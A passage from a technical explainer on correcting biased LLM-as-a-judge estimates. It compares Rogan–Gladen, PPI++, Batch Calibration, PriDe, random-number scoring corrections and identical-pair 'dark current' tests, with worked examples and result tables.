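They tested the interval in 10,000 simulated evaluations for each of 21 true proportions, using a judge with the same two error rates as this example. The interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time. An interval based on the judge's uncorrected verdicts almost never did, except near the few values where the two kinds of error cancel out.

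In their setting, people have to label the items used to measure the judge's errors. A team judging realism often doesn't need human labels, because it knows where its real items came from and can generate the fakes itself. But these fakes may differ from the ones in the corpus. Suppose the judge rejects 70% of the team's own fakes but only 60% of the seller's. It then calls 55% of the corpus real, and the formula estimates the share of real items as 0.42 when it is actually 0.30.

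### Checking part of the corpus by hand

If someone can trace the origin of a random sample of the corpus, for instance through server logs, prediction-powered inference is another option. It starts with the judge's rate on the unchecked items and adds the judge's average error on the checked ones:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(Y_j - \hat Y_j)$$

Here $m$ is the number of checked items, $Y_j$ is 1 if item $j$ is real, and $\hat Y_j$ is 1 if the judge calls it real. If 30% of the checked queries are real but the judge calls 48% of them real, the average error is −0.18 and the estimate is 0.48 − 0.18 = 0.30. The method doesn't need separate error rates for real items and fakes, and it measures the judge on the seller's own fakes.

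A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are poor predictors of the truth:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat p_{\text{unchecked}} - \hat p_{\text{checked}})$$

The estimator starts from $\bar Y$, the proportion of checked items that are real, and uses the judge only to adjust for differences between the two samples. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 removes this adjustment, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference.

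Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The next table applies their variance formulas to the example, with 1,000 unchecked queries. The first four rows use a random sample of 200 checked queries, of which 60 are real.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
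|---|---|---|
| Checked queries alone, without the judge | 0.30 | ±0.064 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.30 | ±0.070 |
| PPI++ ($\lambda$ = 0.42) | 0.30 | ±0.055 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from the checked queries | 0.30 | ±0.109 |
| Rogan–Gladen, 100 known-real items and 100 known fakes | 0.30 | ±0.120 |

With these invented numbers, only PPI++ does better than ignoring the judge. The same can happen with real data. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. For every judge, using the human labels directly gave a lower variance than using them to correct the judge with Rogan–Gladen. By their formula, a judge with equal error rates has to be right more than 85% of the time on both groups before the correction can give the lower variance, even with unlimited items to judge. On AlpacaEval,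 another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

As a rule of thumb for prediction-powered inference, Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's scores and the human labels, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the example has a squared correlation of 0.30, which fits its modest gain. Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 human labels to calculate results.

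Rogan–Gladen is the better choice when the labelled items come from a different source than the corpus being measured. Suppose the 200 checked queries came from an older corpus that was 60% real. The judge would have called 66% of them real, so its average error would have been only −0.06. Prediction-powered inference would then estimate the proportion of real queries in the new corpus as 0.42, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 0.30. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that changed the true proportion but kept the judge's error rates fixed.

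### Error rates borrowed from another dataset

But the error rates often change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when a team measures a judge's error rates once and uses them to compare two models. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The table shows the results in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. A positive difference means Gemma was more accurate.

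| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| $J$ on Gemma's answers | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| $J$ on Qwen's answers | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| True difference in accuracy | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, correcting with shared error rates more than doubled the judge's error, and the true value fell well outside the interval. The correction divides any mismatch in error rates by $J$, so a mismatch distorts the result most when the judge is weak. PPI++ gave the correct direction but overestimated the gap.

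Mathematics is the more worrying case. The difference between the two values of $J$ was small enough that it could have been chance, so a check would not have clearly revealed a problem. Yet the correction with shared rates still put Qwen ahead with high confidence, although the models were almost equally accurate.

A team comparing synthetic datasets faces the same risk if it measures specificity on one generator's fakes and applies it to another's. In LENS, each candidate also has its own rubric, which can change both error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and $J$ with intervals, separately for each model, and making a weaker claim when these estimates are poor. Switching to whichever method gives the most favourable answer does not fix the problem.

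### Baselines that don't use real data

Some corrections try to measure a judge's preferences with substitute inputs instead of real items. Their results are easier to interpret as bias, provided the substitutes contain nothing the judge can recognise.

The oldest of these in the literature on prompting is contextual calibration, the "N/A" correction from the section on the arithmetic. *Calibrate Before Use* found that GPT-3 favored answers that appear often in the prompt's examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in the training data. On a test with equal numbers of each category, for instance, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correction uses an empty input because that should reveal all three biases.

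"N/A" is a poor baseline for judging realism, though, because it is not a plausible headline and a good judge should call it synthetic. Dividing by that answer would treat the judge's skill as bias. A real baseline can cause the same mistake in the other direction.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found a similar failure on QNLI, a test in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the two texts match, and the model tends to treat the second as an answer to the first. Their alternative uses the model's average output over a batch of actual test items, without labels. They tested both corrections on two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023:

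| Accuracy | Uncorrected | "N/A" baseline | Batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, smaller model | 81.2% | 56.9% | 82.5% |
| Average of 13 tasks, smaller model | 66.2% | 62.4% | 74.4% |
| Average of 13 tasks, larger model | 75.2% | 77.8% | 81.1% |

The batch average worked well with only about ten items. But it can't be used to estimate how much of a corpus is real, because it pulls the corpus's average score towards the neutral value. If a batch is 90% synthetic and the judge labels it correctly, the correction treats most of the "synthetic" verdicts as bias. A baseline from equal numbers of known real and synthetic items is safer.

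Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that scales the batch average before subtracting it, using labelled examples to choose the scale. In one test, with 128 labelled examples, it came close to the best possible setting. Average accuracy across the 13 tasks rose only from 74.3% to 75.3%, and on several tasks it fell slightly.

#### Permuting the labels

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, then developed PriDe ("debiasing with prior estimation"), which measures a preference for option labels such as A and B. Moving every correct answer to option A raised one Llama model's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. Much of the preference was for the letters themselves. For GPT-3.5, removing the letters cut the imbalance between options from 5.5 to 1.0 on one benchmark, while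 shuffling them left it at 5.1.

The method keeps the labels in place and rotates the contents, so that every content appears once beside every label. It then averages the log probability of each label $d$ over the $n$ arrangements:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{I}\ln P(d \mid x^{I})\right)$$

Here $x^I$ is the question with its answer contents in arrangement $I$. Each content appears equally often beside each label, so the effect of content cancels and only the preference for the label remains. The team estimates this preference on a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and divides the answer probabilities for the other questions by it.

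Suppose a judge chooses between "dataset A" and "dataset B" for one headline. It gives A a probability of 0.8 when A is the real dataset and 0.5 when A is the synthetic one. The odds of A are therefore 4 and 1. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of 2, so the judge's prior probability for A is 0.667. Dividing the odds of A by 2 in each arrangement gives the real dataset a probability of 0.667 in both.

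With actual models, the estimated preferences carried over fairly well from one subject to another, although accuracy fell slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe needs no labels, so *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) could still use it as a baseline with a small unlabelled set. But PriDe measures only the preference for A or B, and a judge with no such preference can still be unable to tell real headlines from fake ones.

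#### Asking for random numbers

A judge may also favour particular numbers. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, ask the model for a random integer on the scoring scale, using ten differently worded prompts, and average the probabilities it assigns to each number. An unbiased model would choose them all equally often. During scoring, they adjust each number's logit, here the model's unnormalised score before it becomes a probability:

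$$l'(y) = l(y) + \lambda\left[\ln U(y) - \ln P_{\text{random}}(y)\right]$$

$U(y)$ is the uniform probability, such as 0.2 on a five-point scale. If the model picks 3 with probability 0.4 and $\lambda$ is 1, the correction halves the weight on 3. A second version puts the instructions for the scoring task before the request for a random number, because the model's preference for certain numbers can vary between tasks.

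They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100:

| Task | Uncorrected | "N/A" baseline | Random numbers | Random numbers, with task instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 13.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 61.9 | 68.1 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
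| Relatedness of two sentences | 56.3 | 62.8 | 58.1 | 61.7 |

The version with task instructions beat the "N/A" baseline on two tasks and did worse on the other two. Its largest gain, on sentence similarity, came mainly from one Llama model whose correlation rose from 7 to 47. Without that model, the version's average would be 77.6, compared with 77.3 for "N/A" and 75.5 with no correction.

The method avoids the recognition problem because a random number has no correct answer. Its weakness is that it assumes a model has the same habits when picking numbers as when scoring text. It also needs access to the model's probabilities and a labelled sample to choose $\lambda$. For a judge that answers in words, as in LENS, a team would have to ask it to pick at random from the five phrases instead.

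### Pairs of identical items

A judge comparing two identical items has no reason to prefer either, so if the prompt allows ties, any verdict except a tie is an error. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls this error "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary identical answers. When both answers were empty or contained only spaces, it chose a winner in all 80 comparisons. Those comparisons repeated just two prompts, so they show a consistent reaction to blank inputs but not how often it would occur with other prompts. Pooling the results would suggest that the model prefers one of two identical answers 67% of the time. A correction based on the blank answers would have adjusted for a preference that didn't appear with ordinary text.

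The clean result on duplicates was also misleading. The same model compared 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, with each pair shown in both orders. It never called a tie, and in 58 pairs it chose the same position both times. It seems to have called ties on duplicates because the text was identical, rather than because the quality was equal. Real-against-real comparisons use different items of similar realism, so they are closer to the cases where position bias matters.

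A judge that avoids false preferences may still be bad at picking the better answer. In their main experiment, Usami and colleagues had two Qwen models judge 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for judges. Each task had one pair of identical answers and one pair in which one answer was better. They used a neutral prompt and a strict one, and required the lower bound on the success rate to reach 75%.

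| Judge and prompt | False preferences | Better answer chosen | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% | Pass |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% | Miss |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% | Pass |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% | Miss |

The strict prompt made Qwen2.5 more cautious. In the 204 comparisons where one answer was better, its ties rose from 1 to 67 and its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. That could be worthwhile if a wrong choice is much worse than a tie. Qwen3.6 missed the threshold by only half a point, which is too small a gap to call it a bad judge.

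The opposite combination also occurred. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b chose the better answer 89.2% of the time but invented a preference in 2 of the 102 identical pairs. That is about 2%, but with so few pairs, the true rate could still be above the study's 5% limit.

Even a judge that passes both tests may fail on one kind of item. In a larger test of 485 tasks, a Qwen3.5 judge with the strict prompt passed overall, choosing the better answer in 79.7% of comparisons, but it did so in only 37.7% of comparisons on tasks about following precise instructions. A realism judge could likewise do well on average across all fakes but miss most of those from one generator, so the control should include a separate score for each generator.

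### Matching the correction to the question

| Question | Data needed | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the judge tell real items from fakes? | Known-real items and convincing fakes | Sensitivity, specificity and $J$ | Applies only to similar fakes |
| Does a synthetic dataset score like real data? | Held-back real items, plus fakes as a control | Real-data baseline | A weak judge makes the datasets look alike |
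| How much of a mixed corpus is real, if nobody can trace its items? | Known-real items and fakes like those in the corpus | Rogan–Gladen | Unstable when $J$ is small |
| How much of it is real, if someone can trace a random sample? | The traced sample | PPI++ | The sample must come from the same corpus |
| Does the prompt favour one category? | Unlabelled items with a reasonable mix of categories | Batch Calibration | Removes a true imbalance between categories |
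| Does the judge favour A or B? | A few unlabelled items and the judge's probabilities | PriDe | Doesn't measure skill |
| Does it favour certain numbers? | The judge's probabilities and a small labelled set | Random-number correction | Habits may differ between picking and scoring |
| Does it invent a winner between duplicates? | Identical pairs of ordinary text, with ties allowed | Count of false preferences | Doesn't cover different items of equal quality |
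| Does order change its choice between similar items? | Different real items, shown in both orders | Real-against-real comparisons | Doesn't measure how well it detects fakes |
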